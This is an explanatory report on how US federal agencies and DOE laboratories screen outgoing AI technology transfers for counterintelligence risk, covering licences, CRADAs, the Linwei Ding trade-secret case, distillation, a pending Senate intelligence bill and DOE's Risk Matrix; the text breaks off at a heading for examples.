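# Counterintelligence screening of AI technology transfers by US federal agencies

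## What is transferred, by which agreements, and who reviews it

Counterintelligence is the work of detecting and stopping spying, theft and covert influence by foreign states. It matters for artificial intelligence because US federal agencies and their national laboratories regularly pass AI technology to outsiders by licensing models to companies, selling patents and developing software with partners. They also buy AI systems for their own use. Each of these deals gives rights or access to someone outside the government who may be acting for a foreign state. Agencies screen deals before signing to determine whether they could give such a state technology it should not have. They do this under various statutes, presidential orders and contract clauses, and their practices vary.

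### What AI intellectual property consists of

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware. The related materials are the source code, the curated data (collected, cleaned and labelled text, images or measurements) and the training methods (the settings and stages used to produce the model). Patents protect inventions that their owners have disclosed to the public, while trade secrets protect information that is valuable because competitors lack it. Know-how is what the engineers have learned but mostly not written down, including which approaches failed.

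Legal definitions of intellectual property fit AI technology only loosely. Fermilab's *DEAR 970.5227-3 Technology Transfer Mission* (2024) is the Department of Energy (DOE) technology transfer clause in the contract for that particle physics laboratory near Chicago. It defines intellectual property as data, inventions, patents, trademarks, copyrights, chip layouts, certain protected research results and comparable rights. Model weights presumably count as data, but know-how does not clearly fit any of these categories. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June 2026 directive on AI in national security work, uses a much broader term, the "AI technology stack", which ranges from chips and cloud services through data pipelines and models to finished applications.

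Weights are hard to protect because they are a file, which a thief can copy without removing the original. The owner may not notice the theft, and nobody can recall a copy once it is abroad. Know-how travels with people, through conversations, visits, shared projects and new jobs. COGR's *Research Security Regulations* (2025), a guide from an association of research universities, explains that export law treats telling or showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export". Methods also leak through publication, since a paper describing a result and its training set-up may be enough for a competent team to reproduce it. A rival can also train its own model on a stronger model's outputs, a practice called distillation, without access to the weights.

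People can also extract other secrets from a model. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) gives the example of a safety test on an unreleased model. An evaluator who questions it about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons could receive export-controlled information, even if no rule controls the model itself.

### Four kinds of deal

A licence lets the other party use the property while the owner keeps it. A licence to a published patent gives the licensee legal permission but no new information, because anyone can already read the patent. A licence to an AI model usually comes with weights, code and some help from the people who built it. According to COGR, a university's licence to the claims of a published patent keeps the benefit of the fundamental research exclusion, the rule that largely exempts openly published research from export control, but adding unpublished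 know-how can narrow or remove that benefit. Screeners therefore have to check a licence's attachments as well as its title.

In a sale, or assignment, ownership passes to the buyer, but the government normally keeps some rights. For inventions from joint projects, section 3710a in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* reserves for the government a permanent, paid-up licence to use the invention worldwide. If the laboratory has sold the invention or licensed it exclusively, the government can also force the holder to license others, but only in exceptional circumstances involving health or safety needs, public-use requirements in federal regulations, or the holder's broken promise to manufacture in the United States. National security is not one of these grounds, and none of these powers lets an agency take back what a buyer has already learned.

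Joint development usually takes the form of a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Both sides may contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, but only the partner may contribute money. The laboratory can promise patent licences in advance, and it must offer the partner an exclusive licence, within an agreed field of use, to inventions that laboratory employees make under the agreement. Reviewers therefore have to assess rights to inventions that do not yet exist. As the two teams work together, they also pass on know-how without a written record. Some partners prefer to hire the laboratory and pay its full costs, an arrangement that DOE calls a Strategic Partnership Project.

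When an agency buys AI, the concern is that the supplier may see the agency's data, learn how the agency uses the system, or keep the ability to alter it or switch it off. NSPM-11 directs national security agencies to ensure, by contract clause or other means, that no company or adversary can disable or degrade a system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A contracting officer, the federal official authorized to commit the government to a contract, signs the purchase.

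### Government-run and contractor-run laboratories

Who signs an outgoing deal depends on who runs the laboratory. At a government-run laboratory, the staff are federal employees, and the agency may let the director sign CRADAs and negotiate licences. The agency head can choose to reserve 30 days to reject or amend a CRADA.

At a contractor-run laboratory, the government owns the site and a company, university or nonprofit operates it under contract. Most of the U.S. Department of Energy's (DOE's) national laboratories work this way. The contractor negotiates and signs agreements and often owns the inventions, but it must first send each proposed CRADA to the agency, which has 30 days to approve it, ask for changes or reject it. The agency can waive this requirement. *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements*, a DOE order of August 2026, lets contractors approve low-risk projects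 themselves when the work fits a scope that DOE has approved in advance.

Thirty days is short for a counterintelligence check, so a laboratory that expects difficulty has good reason to start one before it submits the paperwork. At a contractor-run laboratory, the person best placed to notice an unusual partner is usually an employee of the contractor, which DOE appraises each year partly on how well it transfers technology.

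### A duty to transfer and a duty to protect

That appraisal reflects a long line of law. The Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act of 1980 set up transfer offices at federal laboratories. Its current text, in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 3710*, makes it a "continuing responsibility" of the government to ensure full use of the research it pays for. Laboratory directors must see that transfer work counts in a scientist's favour in promotions and evaluations. The Bayh-Dole Act, also of 1980, let small businesses and nonprofit contractors claim title to inventions they make with federal money, while the government receives a licence. Congress later extended that right to DOE's laboratory contractors. Acts of 1986 and 1989 authorised CRADAs, first at government-run laboratories and then at contractor-run ones. Under President Reagan's Executive Order 12591 of April 1987, agency heads "shall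 encourage and facilitate" collaboration with universities and the private sector (Reagan Library, 1987).

The order also imposes a weaker duty to protect technology. An agency that negotiates with a party under foreign control must consider whether that party's government offers Americans comparable access and protects American intellectual property. For export-controlled technology, it must also consider whether that government has adequate measures to prevent diversion to prohibited destinations. The order requires agency heads to encourage transfer, but Section 8 only permits them to exclude technology whose transfer would harm national security.

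Stricter duties apply to narrower classes of information. Section 3710a requires agencies with contractor-run laboratories to safeguard classified information and sensitive unclassified information already protected by law, regulation or executive order. Export controls apply to both government contractors and private companies.

The two duties seldom conflict over classified models or designs on an export control list, but they do over unclassified weights, code and data that no list names yet and that a foreign military would want. DOE's contract clause requires the contractor to take all reasonable measures to give widespread notice of technologies available for transfer. A policy recorded by the Reagan Library (1985) also favors openness, holding that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National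 Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* describes pressure toward restriction. NSPM-33, a presidential memorandum issued at the end of the first Trump administration, called for the protection of federally funded research, and the Biden administration followed with guidance telling agencies to collect more information from universities. Still, withholding unclassified, unlisted material depends largely on someone in authority deciding to object.

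### The reviewing bodies

Several offices can raise that objection, or supply the facts for it:

- The laboratory's transfer office negotiates the deal and is usually the first to look at the partner and the technology, with help from export control staff.
- The agency's counterintelligence office, where there is one, advises on foreign threats; at DOE this is the Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence, which sets the procedures for reviewing CRADAs with foreign participants.
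- The FBI investigates economic espionage, the theft of trade secrets for a foreign government, and warns likely targets, as in the talk by its counterintelligence chief that Mondaq's *FBI Warns Of Evolving Tactics In Trade Secret Theft And Economic Espionage* summarises.
- The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, screens people for security clearances and collects reports of suspicious contacts from companies that hold them, more than 22,000 in fiscal year 2025 according to Mondaq's *Defense Counterintelligence And Security Agency Report Reveals Threats To U.S. Cleared Industry* (2026).
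- The Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security, decides on licences for most exports of civilian technology with military uses.
- The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body that the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, and smaller stakes in firms with critical technology when they bring technical access, a board seat or a say in decisions.

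Commerce can restrict an entire model in one action. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the bureau told the AI company Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to release two of its models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide. Commerce lifted the requirement on 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation.

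### Overlapping reviews instead of one certificate

None of the general instruments requires a final counterintelligence sign-off on every AI transfer. Neither section 3710a nor Executive Order 12591 requires a counterintelligence officer to certify a deal, and NSPM-11 sets no such rule for transfers. The U.S. Department of Energy order comes closest, but under it the counterintelligence office approves only CRADAs for intelligence-related programmes. Under the contract clause at Fermilab, the contractor needs DOE's prior approval on national security grounds only if the technology is classified or sensitive under a provision of the Atomic Energy Act. The contractor does its own export control review for everything else outside fundamental research. The clause also requires a certificate from employees who play a substantial part in a CRADA, but it concerns their financial interests in the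 partner.

A bill in Congress would fill part of this gap. The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), as the intelligence committee reported it in May 2026, would require a written intelligence assessment for the President and the congressional intelligence committees at least 90 days before Commerce licenses an export of American model weights. The bill would also have the Director of National Intelligence seek to set up a counterintelligence office inside Commerce. It would not cover deals that need no export licence, including most licences from a laboratory to an American company.

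Technology transfers are subject to overlapping reviews, each with its own trigger. Commerce reviews exports and deemed exports, and CFIUS reviews foreign investments. If a CRADA partner is from a "country of risk" (in April 2026 China, Russia, Iran, Belarus and North Korea), DOE must check the topic against its Risk Matrix, a graded list of sensitive research areas.

Agencies also screen at different stages. The Pentagon screens the researchers it funds, using their disclosures of foreign money and affiliations. But Military Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found those disclosures going unchecked, with two people overseeing about 27,000 research awards. The Transportation Department uses AI tools to examine lead researchers after it has narrowed the pool of grant applicants.

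A deal may not trigger any of these federal reviews. Suppose a contractor-run laboratory licenses an unclassified model to an American start-up with American founders. Nothing crosses a border, no foreigner buys a stake, and the technology is not nuclear. On the contract clause alone, the contractor's own export control review is the main security check. If a foreign investor buys in two years later, CFIUS may be able to review the investment, provided that someone notices it. Neil Chaudhry, the Transportation Department's senior adviser for AI, described how such investment can be layered in October 2026 remarks to the trade outlet Nextgov/FCW, which The Vanguard USA's *DOT AI screens research grants for China, Russia links* relays. In his example, a Silicon Valley fund backs the start-up, a fund in the Middle East or Malaysia backs the first fund, and a Chinese bank is behind both. When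 the start-up fails, Chaudhry said, the government does not know what happened to the intellectual property it paid for.

### The order of the steps

No rule fixes one sequence for the whole government, and a small purchase may pass through some steps in an afternoon. A full screening runs roughly as follows:

1. Officials judge the threat: which states want this kind of technology, and how they usually try to get it.
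2. They classify the technology, to learn whether it is secret, export-controlled, on an agency's list of sensitive topics, or free to publish.
3. They check the other party, including its owners, its investors and the people who would do the work.
4. They review the agreement itself, for the rights and access it grants and for whether the party may pass them on.
5. They attach certifications, which are signed statements that a fact is true or a review complete, and conditions on how the party may use the technology.
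6. After signing they watch the deal, because a partner's owners, staff and funding can change while it still holds the weights.

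## Assessing the threat: how foreign states obtain AI technology

Officials assess the threat first because the later steps depend on it. Suppose a transfer officer at a national laboratory knows that Chinese companies are short of software for running thousands of chips as one machine. The officer will treat a request for such software with more care than a request for a weather model. Without that knowledge, the officer would have only general lists of countries and sensitive topics to go by.

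### What a threat assessment asks

A threat assessment is a judgement about which foreign states or groups might try to obtain something and how. In a February 2026 order on managing its intelligence work, the Department of Energy (2026) defines foreign intelligence as information about the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of foreign governments, organisations and persons. Applying this definition to a technology transfer means asking which state wants the technology and for what purpose, what it already has and what it lacks, and how it has tried to obtain similar technology before.

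The value of an AI transfer to a foreign state depends largely on what that state already has. A laboratory model on a sensitive-sounding subject gives a foreign military little if it performs no better than one anyone can download. Training code that removes a known bottleneck may help that military a great deal, even if no control list covers the code.

These assessments are seldom certain. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the department's order cites, sets standards for analysis across the intelligence agencies, including how analysts express uncertainty. The U.S. Senate's intelligence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027, described earlier, would write those standards into law. Analysts would have to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumption, and give both a likelihood and their confidence in it. They would also have to weigh plausible alternatives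 and name the signs that would change their judgement. In a technology deal, the obvious alternative is an innocent one, since most companies that ask for a model presumably want to build a product with it. The bill would also require assessments to arrive in time for readers to act on them, which matters when an agency has 30 days to object to a CRADA.

### Who writes the assessment and who sees it

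The Department of Energy (DOE) order *Counterintelligence Program* (2004) sets up local counterintelligence offices, each under a senior counterintelligence officer. Some offices serve several sites. Every site's plan must include a threat analysis specific to that site, which the office keeps up to date. The office draws on information from the FBI and the intelligence agencies, and on its own interviews with staff who travel abroad or host foreign visitors. DOE headquarters keeps a classified database of foreign contacts across its sites, which could show, for example, that one company has approached several laboratories. The order covers unclassified and proprietary information as well as classified information, so it applies to most laboratory AI.

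The 2026 order replaced a 1992 order on foreign intelligence but did not cancel the 2004 order. It requires contracting officers to put its contractor rules into every laboratory management contract, which takes time because contractors may first assess the cost. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*, a list of the DOE directives that bind the laboratory, includes changes made in August 2026 but still lists the 2004 order and not the 2026 order.

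The newer order makes the Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence responsible for all such work at DOE sites. The office is also the main channel through which a laboratory can ask the intelligence agencies for help. It must review many of the laboratories' foreign engagements, including CRADAs and Strategic Partnership Projects, and must look at foreign ownership or involvement in the other party. The order does not name licences, although its list of reviews ends with "and others". In the gap described earlier, where a laboratory licenses technology to an American company with no visible foreign tie, the transfer office would probably have only the site's general threat analysis to rely on.

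The senior counterintelligence officer is employed by the contractor that runs the laboratory but answers on the substance of the work to the Washington office, which must agree to the appointment. If the officer, the laboratory and the local federal manager cannot agree on the risk of a foreign engagement, the laboratory must refer the decision to Under Secretary level. There the laboratory's director, the federal manager, the senior counterintelligence officer and the two top counterintelligence officials meet to accept or refuse the risk and settle any safeguards. Neither the officer nor the laboratory can therefore decide a disputed case alone. Because escalation takes very senior people's time, both sides have a reason to settle at a lower level.

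Under the 2026 order, the local federal managers who decide on technology transfers have no automatic access to the most closely held intelligence and must show a need to know. A manager may therefore learn that a partner is a concern without learning why, which makes it hard to weigh the concern against the value of the project.

### Insider theft and the Ding case

The best documented theft of AI technology was by an employee and involved no deal. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal cloud account, according to trial evidence summarised in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, the software that joins thousands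 of chips into one supercomputer, and a network card that Google designed for those machines. The secrets concerned the technology for training and running large models, not the models themselves.

During the same period Ding was building a career in China. Around June 2022 he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was founding his own, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document from November 2023 that referred to Google's platform of ten thousand processors and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Late that year he applied to a Shanghai government plan to attract skilled people to China, and wrote of giving the country computing infrastructure at an international level. These documents suggest that Chinese backers would pay for the engineering that turns chips into a working cluster,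 although one founder's sales pitch is weak evidence of what a government wants.

Ding did not tell Google about either company. According to prosecutors, while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his identification card so that he would appear to be at the office. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned and more than a year and a half after he began copying them.

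To guard against this kind of conduct, the 2004 DOE order requires federal laboratory employees to report substantial professional, personal or financial relationships with people affiliated with sensitive countries. The rule depends on the employee's honesty, and someone in Ding's position would not have reported anything. A laboratory that licenses an AI system also takes on the risk of insiders at the licensee, whom it did not hire and cannot supervise.

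A federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of the espionage counts. Miller (2026) reported in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* that the judge found prosecutors had failed to prove Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government. The judge's order assessed his intent during the months of the copying, May 2022 to April 2023. Ding's application to the Shanghai talent plan, perhaps the clearest sign that he wanted to help the Chinese state, came months later.

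The theft convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives the standard range as zero to six months, which the judge thought too low given how serious the theft was. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts.

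The State Department then acted without a court, imposing sanctions on 19 October on Zhisuan, the Chinese start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. It used a law enacted in early 2023 against the theft of American trade secrets. According to the department, MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan and is seeking to have the sanctions lifted, as Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and attributed the country's AI progress to long investment in basic research, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The sanctions gave screeners an immediate reason to look for MiraclePlus among a start-up's investors.

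### Recruiters, false employees and business contacts

Foreign intelligence services also try to recruit insiders. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary on Mondaq of a talk by Roman Rozhavsky, who heads counterintelligence at the FBI, intelligence officers or their proxies now set up online consulting companies staffed by AI-generated personas and offer specialists paid work. The early tasks are harmless, such as a research paper or a policy analysis, but the "client" later asks for classified data or company secrets. The AI tools remove the clumsy language that used to be a warning sign.

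Rozhavsky also described foreign agents who take remote jobs at American companies, often under a stolen American identity. An accomplice in the United States keeps the computer that hides their location. A company that a laboratory has already vetted may hire such a worker, and the laboratory's code would then reach a foreign agent even though the company's owners and directors had passed every check.

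Ordinary business contacts are harder to judge because a real customer asks many of the same questions. Under the 2004 DOE order, employees should report, for example, requests for documents that are unexpected or unrelated to the purpose of the meeting, requests to carry a package or letter back to the United States for mailing, and offers of foreign money to pay for travel. In a licence negotiation, the nearest equivalent might be a bidder who shows little interest in price or field of use and keeps asking how the training data was cleaned.

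The suspicious contacts that companies report to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency are not confirmed attempts at espionage. The reports also come only from companies with security clearances, which a start-up licensing an unclassified model may not have.

A case at OpenAI shows how easily conclusions about an insider can go beyond the evidence. Timothy Frudd reported in The Epoch Times in October 2026 that Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi software engineer at the company, had been arrested for allegedly hiding a sophisticated recording device in one of its offices. According to the court complaint, staff often used the office for highly confidential meetings, including meetings on dealings with governments, product plans and strategic decisions. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the incident showed how far people would go to challenge or keep up with American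 leadership in AI. As of early December 2026, however, Alfozan was charged with intercepting communications, not with acting for a foreign government, and the charge remained an allegation.

The complaint is relevant to screening regardless of who the recordings were for. An agency that buys AI discusses its needs with the supplier, and a recording of those discussions could reveal how the agency plans to use the system. A check limited to DOE's countries of risk would also not have flagged a Saudi employee.

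### Distillation

Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, requires putting a large number of questions to the stronger model, but no insider or stolen file. Developers routinely do this with their own models to get a smaller one that costs less to run. An outsider who does it to a competitor's model gets much of the behaviour that the competitor paid to produce, but not the weights, the original training data or the kind of engineering knowledge that Ding took. The copy is likely to be weakest where the outsider asked few questions.

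In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competing models. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in July talks, according to a November Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In the same report, an unnamed American official said Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. An assessor who attributes every Chinese advance to copying will underrate what Chinese laboratories can do by themselves.

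Screening deals cannot stop someone from copying a model by collecting its answers, because the copier only has to open an account and accept the same terms as any other customer. Each question may be harmless, and only the pattern across thousands of them reveals the copying. Government-funded AI is exposed in the same way. A laboratory may carefully investigate an American start-up before licensing a model to it, but if the start-up offers the model through a public website, anyone with an account can collect its answers. Whoever runs the service has to protect the model by watching for bulk collection and closing accounts. A laboratory can help by setting terms for how a licensee offers the model, just as it can require security for the weights.

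The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) directs the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to seek voluntary reports from AI companies about foreign attempts to extract a model's capabilities. Companies may not want to admit that outsiders have copied their products, and they would not have to report it.

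### What prosecutors have to prove

The Ding case depended on the difference between two federal crimes. Both apply only to trade secrets, which the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep secret. Ding's lawyers argued that his documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret, but the jury disagreed.

| | Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. 1832) |
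|---|---|---|
| Act | Knowingly stealing, copying, sending or receiving a trade secret without authority, or attempting or conspiring to do so | The same |
| Who gains | A foreign government, a body it controls, or its agent | Anyone other than the owner |
| Further state of mind | Intending or knowing that the offence will bring that foreign benefit | Intending to turn the secret to another's economic benefit, and intending or knowing that this will injure the owner |
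| Link to commerce | None | The secret relates to a product or service in, or meant for, interstate or foreign commerce |
| Longest prison term per count | 15 years | 10 years |

The commerce requirement may matter for government laboratories. Code that a laboratory wrote for its own research, with no product planned, fits section 1831 more easily than section 1832. Under either section, a laboratory that shares weights with partners without marking them confidential or limiting who may see them makes it harder to show later that it took reasonable measures to keep them secret.

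Under section 1831 prosecutors have to connect the theft to a state, for example through a "foreign instrumentality", which is an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. A private start-up does not count merely because it is in Shanghai. Making the connection is much easier when the defendant is state-owned, but a conviction is still not guaranteed. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped its 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned enterprise, and three subsidiaries, and gave up the right to bring the charges again (Sidley, *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*).

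Threat assessors judge whether a foreign state would probably gain from a transfer, while prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt what one person knew at a particular time. Assessors can therefore infer little from a low number of convictions about how much technology is leaving the country.

### What the Senate bill would change

Section 810 of the Senate bill would remove much of the difficulty that caused the espionage charges against Ding to fail. It would extend the term "foreign instrumentality" to any organisation domiciled in a covered nation, which the committee explains as meaning Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Prosecutors in a case like Ding's would then need to show only that the thief knew the theft would help a company based in China, including the thief's own, and not any government role.

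The new test would cover a private Chinese company with no tie to the state and, as worded, even an American firm's Chinese subsidiary. A front company in Malaysia or Singapore would still fall under the old test, so prosecutors would have to prove that a government backed it. Belarus, which is on DOE's list of countries of risk, is not among the four countries.

Section 811 repeats the change to that definition and makes several others:

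- Economic espionage would no longer require a "benefit" to a foreign government. Any advantage would do, and so would injury or disadvantage to the United States. On the bill's wording, a thief who harmed a federal agency could commit the offence even if no foreign government gained.
- Sending a trade secret out of the country knowingly and without authority would become a crime in itself, with up to five years in prison for a person. Prosecutors would not have to prove an intention to benefit anyone or to injure the owner. An organisation would face a fine of at least three times the secret's value to the victim.
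- Soliciting or persuading someone to commit either kind of theft would carry up to ten years. That would reach the recruiter behind a sham consultancy even if the target never handed anything over.
- American courts could hear cases about conduct abroad when the victim is an American citizen, permanent resident or company, or when the offence used communications in US commerce or the American financial system.

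The offence of sending secrets abroad would probably affect laboratories most. A researcher who knowingly emails a partner's unpublished training method to a colleague overseas could face prosecution, even without intending harm. Neither section mentions distillation, and these changes would probably do little to prevent it, because answers that a company gives to any paying customer are hard to describe as secret.

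The committee reported the bill on 20 May 2026, and it went on the Senate calendar the same day. The committee published its explanatory report, which recommends passage, on 5 August. To become law, the bill must pass both chambers, and then either the President must sign it or Congress must override a veto.

### New channels for threat information

Section 606 of the same bill provides for the Commerce counterintelligence office mentioned earlier, which would be in the department's headquarters, near its leaders. The Director of National Intelligence would appoint an intelligence employee with counterintelligence experience to head it for three years, and the Commerce Secretary would appoint the deputy. The office would have to promptly pass threat information to the right Commerce staff. It would also create ways for Commerce's technical experts, including those without clearances, to share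 what they know with intelligence analysts. That could be valuable for AI, because the person who understands why a piece of training code matters may not have a clearance.

Section 505 would create an Office of Counterintelligence within Treasury's intelligence office. Treasury chairs CFIUS, so the new office might help with foreign investment cases, although the committee's summary does not assign it that role.

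Section 701 would set up a three-year pilot programme in which the National Security Agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center shares threat intelligence with developers of the most advanced AI models. The committee wrote that it had repeatedly heard of a gap in dealing with leading AI firms and researchers on counterintelligence risks. It also favours faster clearances, or one-time access to secret briefings, for some of them. In its report, the committee directs the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to develop a strategy for briefing AI companies and, where appropriate, academic and nonprofit researchers. These measures concern developers more than the laboratory transfer officers who negotiate licences, and neither section 701 nor the strategy mentions those officers.

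Under President Biden, the Justice and Commerce departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to keep critical technology from hostile states. It has reportedly been disbanded, but Steptoe's lawyers, in their 2026 note on the FBI talk, still described it as a maturing part of enforcement. They expected trade secret cases to remain a priority whoever leads the Justice Department.

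## Classifying the AI technology

Officials learn from the threat assessment which states want a kind of technology. They then need to determine which rules already cover the item in the deal. An item may be classified, export-controlled, sensitive without any law controlling it, or open. One AI system can fall into several of these groups, for example when its code is public but its weights were trained on export-controlled data. Screeners therefore have to sort the weights, code, data, documentation and promised technical help separately.

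### Four groups and the reviews they bring

| Group | What puts an AI item in it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Classified | Secret training data, a secret design or a secret use | Only cleared people who need the item may receive it, and a DOE laboratory contractor needs the department's approval to transfer it |
| Export-controlled | An entry on a control list, a forbidden use or user, or a letter from the Commerce Department | The owner may need a government licence before releasing it abroad or to a foreign person in the United States |
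| Sensitive but uncontrolled | A place on an agency's own list, such as DOE's Risk Matrix | The agency applies its own checks, at DOE mainly when the other side comes from a country of risk |
| Open | Publication, or research meant for publication without restriction | The transfer office carries out its ordinary review |

The Department of Energy (DOE)'s *Science & Technology (S&T) Risk Matrix* (2026) grew out of a December 2018 policy memorandum. It is meant for emerging research that classification and export rules do not reach. The export rules are the State Department's on arms, Commerce's on civilian technology with military uses, and DOE's on nuclear technology (Part 810). Reviewers must consult the classification and export control guidance as well as the matrix, so a harmless grade in the matrix does not clear a technology for export.

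Items that mix open and restricted parts are common. Nuclear weapons laboratories use Trilinos, an open-source mathematical library, with their own components that contain classified or export-controlled parameters. Those components never leave a secure network, and the laboratories join them to the open code only when they build and run a program. A trained model is harder to divide because training blends all the data into one set of weights, and developers have no reliable way to remove what a single sensitive file contributed.

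### What the colours mean

The laboratories' chief research officers and DOE revise the matrix each year. They focused the 2025 revision on AI. The current version, which took effect in April 2026, covers six fields: quantum technology, high-performance computing, AI, batteries, biotechnology and particle accelerators.

Green topics have no economic sensitivity and need no extra controls. Yellow topics could become red or call for more vigilance than usual. Red topics, which DOE also calls restricted, could do "significant harm to critical national interests" if a laboratory shared them with a country of risk without vetting and approval. Early research and first prototypes are seldom red. Reviewers classify a project by how ready its technology is, not by the performance its leaders hope to reach.

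The matrix is mainly about economic competition. By design, the AI section leaves out security concerns such as technology with both civilian and military uses, or deliberately biased models. An AI method that would help a foreign air force but has little commercial value could therefore be rated green, and only export control, classification or an alert counterintelligence officer would catch it. The biotechnology section is less strict about this boundary, and its yellow topics include safeguards against AI misuse and tests of AI systems' risks.

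### How an AI item gets its colour

The Department of Energy defines an algorithm as a problem-solving recipe that exists independently of data, and gives the example of gradient descent, which improves a result in small repeated steps. A model is a structure whose weights an algorithm has learned from data. A surrogate model uses less computation to approximate something slow or expensive to run, such as a detailed physics simulation. Reviewers can judge an algorithm apart from any data, but a model or surrogate depends on its underlying data and usually shares that data's sensitivity.

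DOE also distinguishes advances that improve AI in general from advances that give a field such as batteries a new capability. Reviewers give field-specific advances the colour of their field, because DOE reasons that the economic value lies mostly in expert knowledge of that field. The AI section has three groups of topics: fundamental technology, data and models.

| Group | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|
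| Fundamental technology: algorithms | Basic research that scientists ordinarily publish, with no foreseeable harm to US commercial interests | Algorithms tailored to yellow data, or applicable to yellow fields and likely to save time, data or energy "with significant economic interest" |
| Fundamental technology: software and system libraries | Green algorithms put into code; routine development, debugging and adaptation to new machines | Yellow algorithms put into code; order-of-magnitude gains on commercially important hardware, or in the cost of AI for yellow fields |
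| Data and ways of curating it | Readily available data, data that earlier agreements made open, and standard methods | Yellow data and anything derived from it; methods likely to give a yellow field an order of magnitude more data |
| Models and agents | Models of green data or simulations; agents that work only in green fields | Models of yellow data, or with yellow outputs or capabilities; agents with targets in yellow fields |

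A model trained only on green data can still be yellow, because its classification depends on its outputs as well as its inputs. DOE gives two materials models as examples. One takes years of expert work and experiments to find a handful of candidate materials, and it is green unless the materials themselves are not. The other instantly produces physical data for unknown or very valuable materials, and it may warrant a yellow rating.

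"Order of magnitude" normally means a factor of ten, but here DOE deliberately leaves the meaning to reviewers. Doubling one measure may be as ground-breaking as a tenfold gain in another. Reviewers must distinguish large but ordinary improvements from those that could disrupt a market.

The word "applicable" is even more open to interpretation. Nearly all general training methods can be applied to battery data, though few are tailored to it. On a literal reading, any general method with a large enough commercial benefit would be yellow. DOE's guidance points to a narrower reading, because it favours doing steady, expected work in public, where the whole field advances faster, and reserves controls for unusual gains.

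A topic's colour can also conflict with the threat assessment. The secrets Linwei Ding took from Google included software for joining thousands of chips into one supercomputer. In the matrix, general-purpose system software that a laboratory writes for its supercomputers is green, with no yellow topics listed beyond what other rules protect. DOE argues that this software depends on open collaboration, which is true of much of it. A screener who knows that a foreign state lacks such software still has reason to examine a transfer more closely than the colour requires.

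### The missing red column

The published tables for all six fields have only green and yellow columns. Berkeley Lab, a DOE laboratory in California, explains that the public copy, which it calls the "unmarked version", leaves out the restricted topics. According to an appendix to the matrix, this is because DOE treats the restricted information in it as controlled unclassified information, which agencies must protect even though it is not secret.

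The public copy omits the red topics, presumably because DOE does not want to give foreign states a list of the topics its laboratories think most valuable. An outside company or university can work out that a model is probably not green, but it cannot look up whether the model is red. Anyone who reads only the public copy may think yellow is the highest grade. As a result, a partner may learn late in a negotiation that a project needs much heavier review.

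The appendices still reveal part of what is missing. Laboratory designs for new kinds of computer should be red if they promise to improve speed or energy use by several orders of magnitude. AI research that uses restricted training data is also restricted. Research on a single method of attacking or defending AI systems is usually green, but a complete security framework that someone may deploy or sell should be yellow or red, to the extent that it reveals what such systems can do. DOE compares this with airport security, where research on scanners is public but checkpoint thresholds are closely guarded. The guidance also mentions a test of "acknowledged commercial interest", a phrase that appears in none of the public tables and may come from the red column.

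### Three examples

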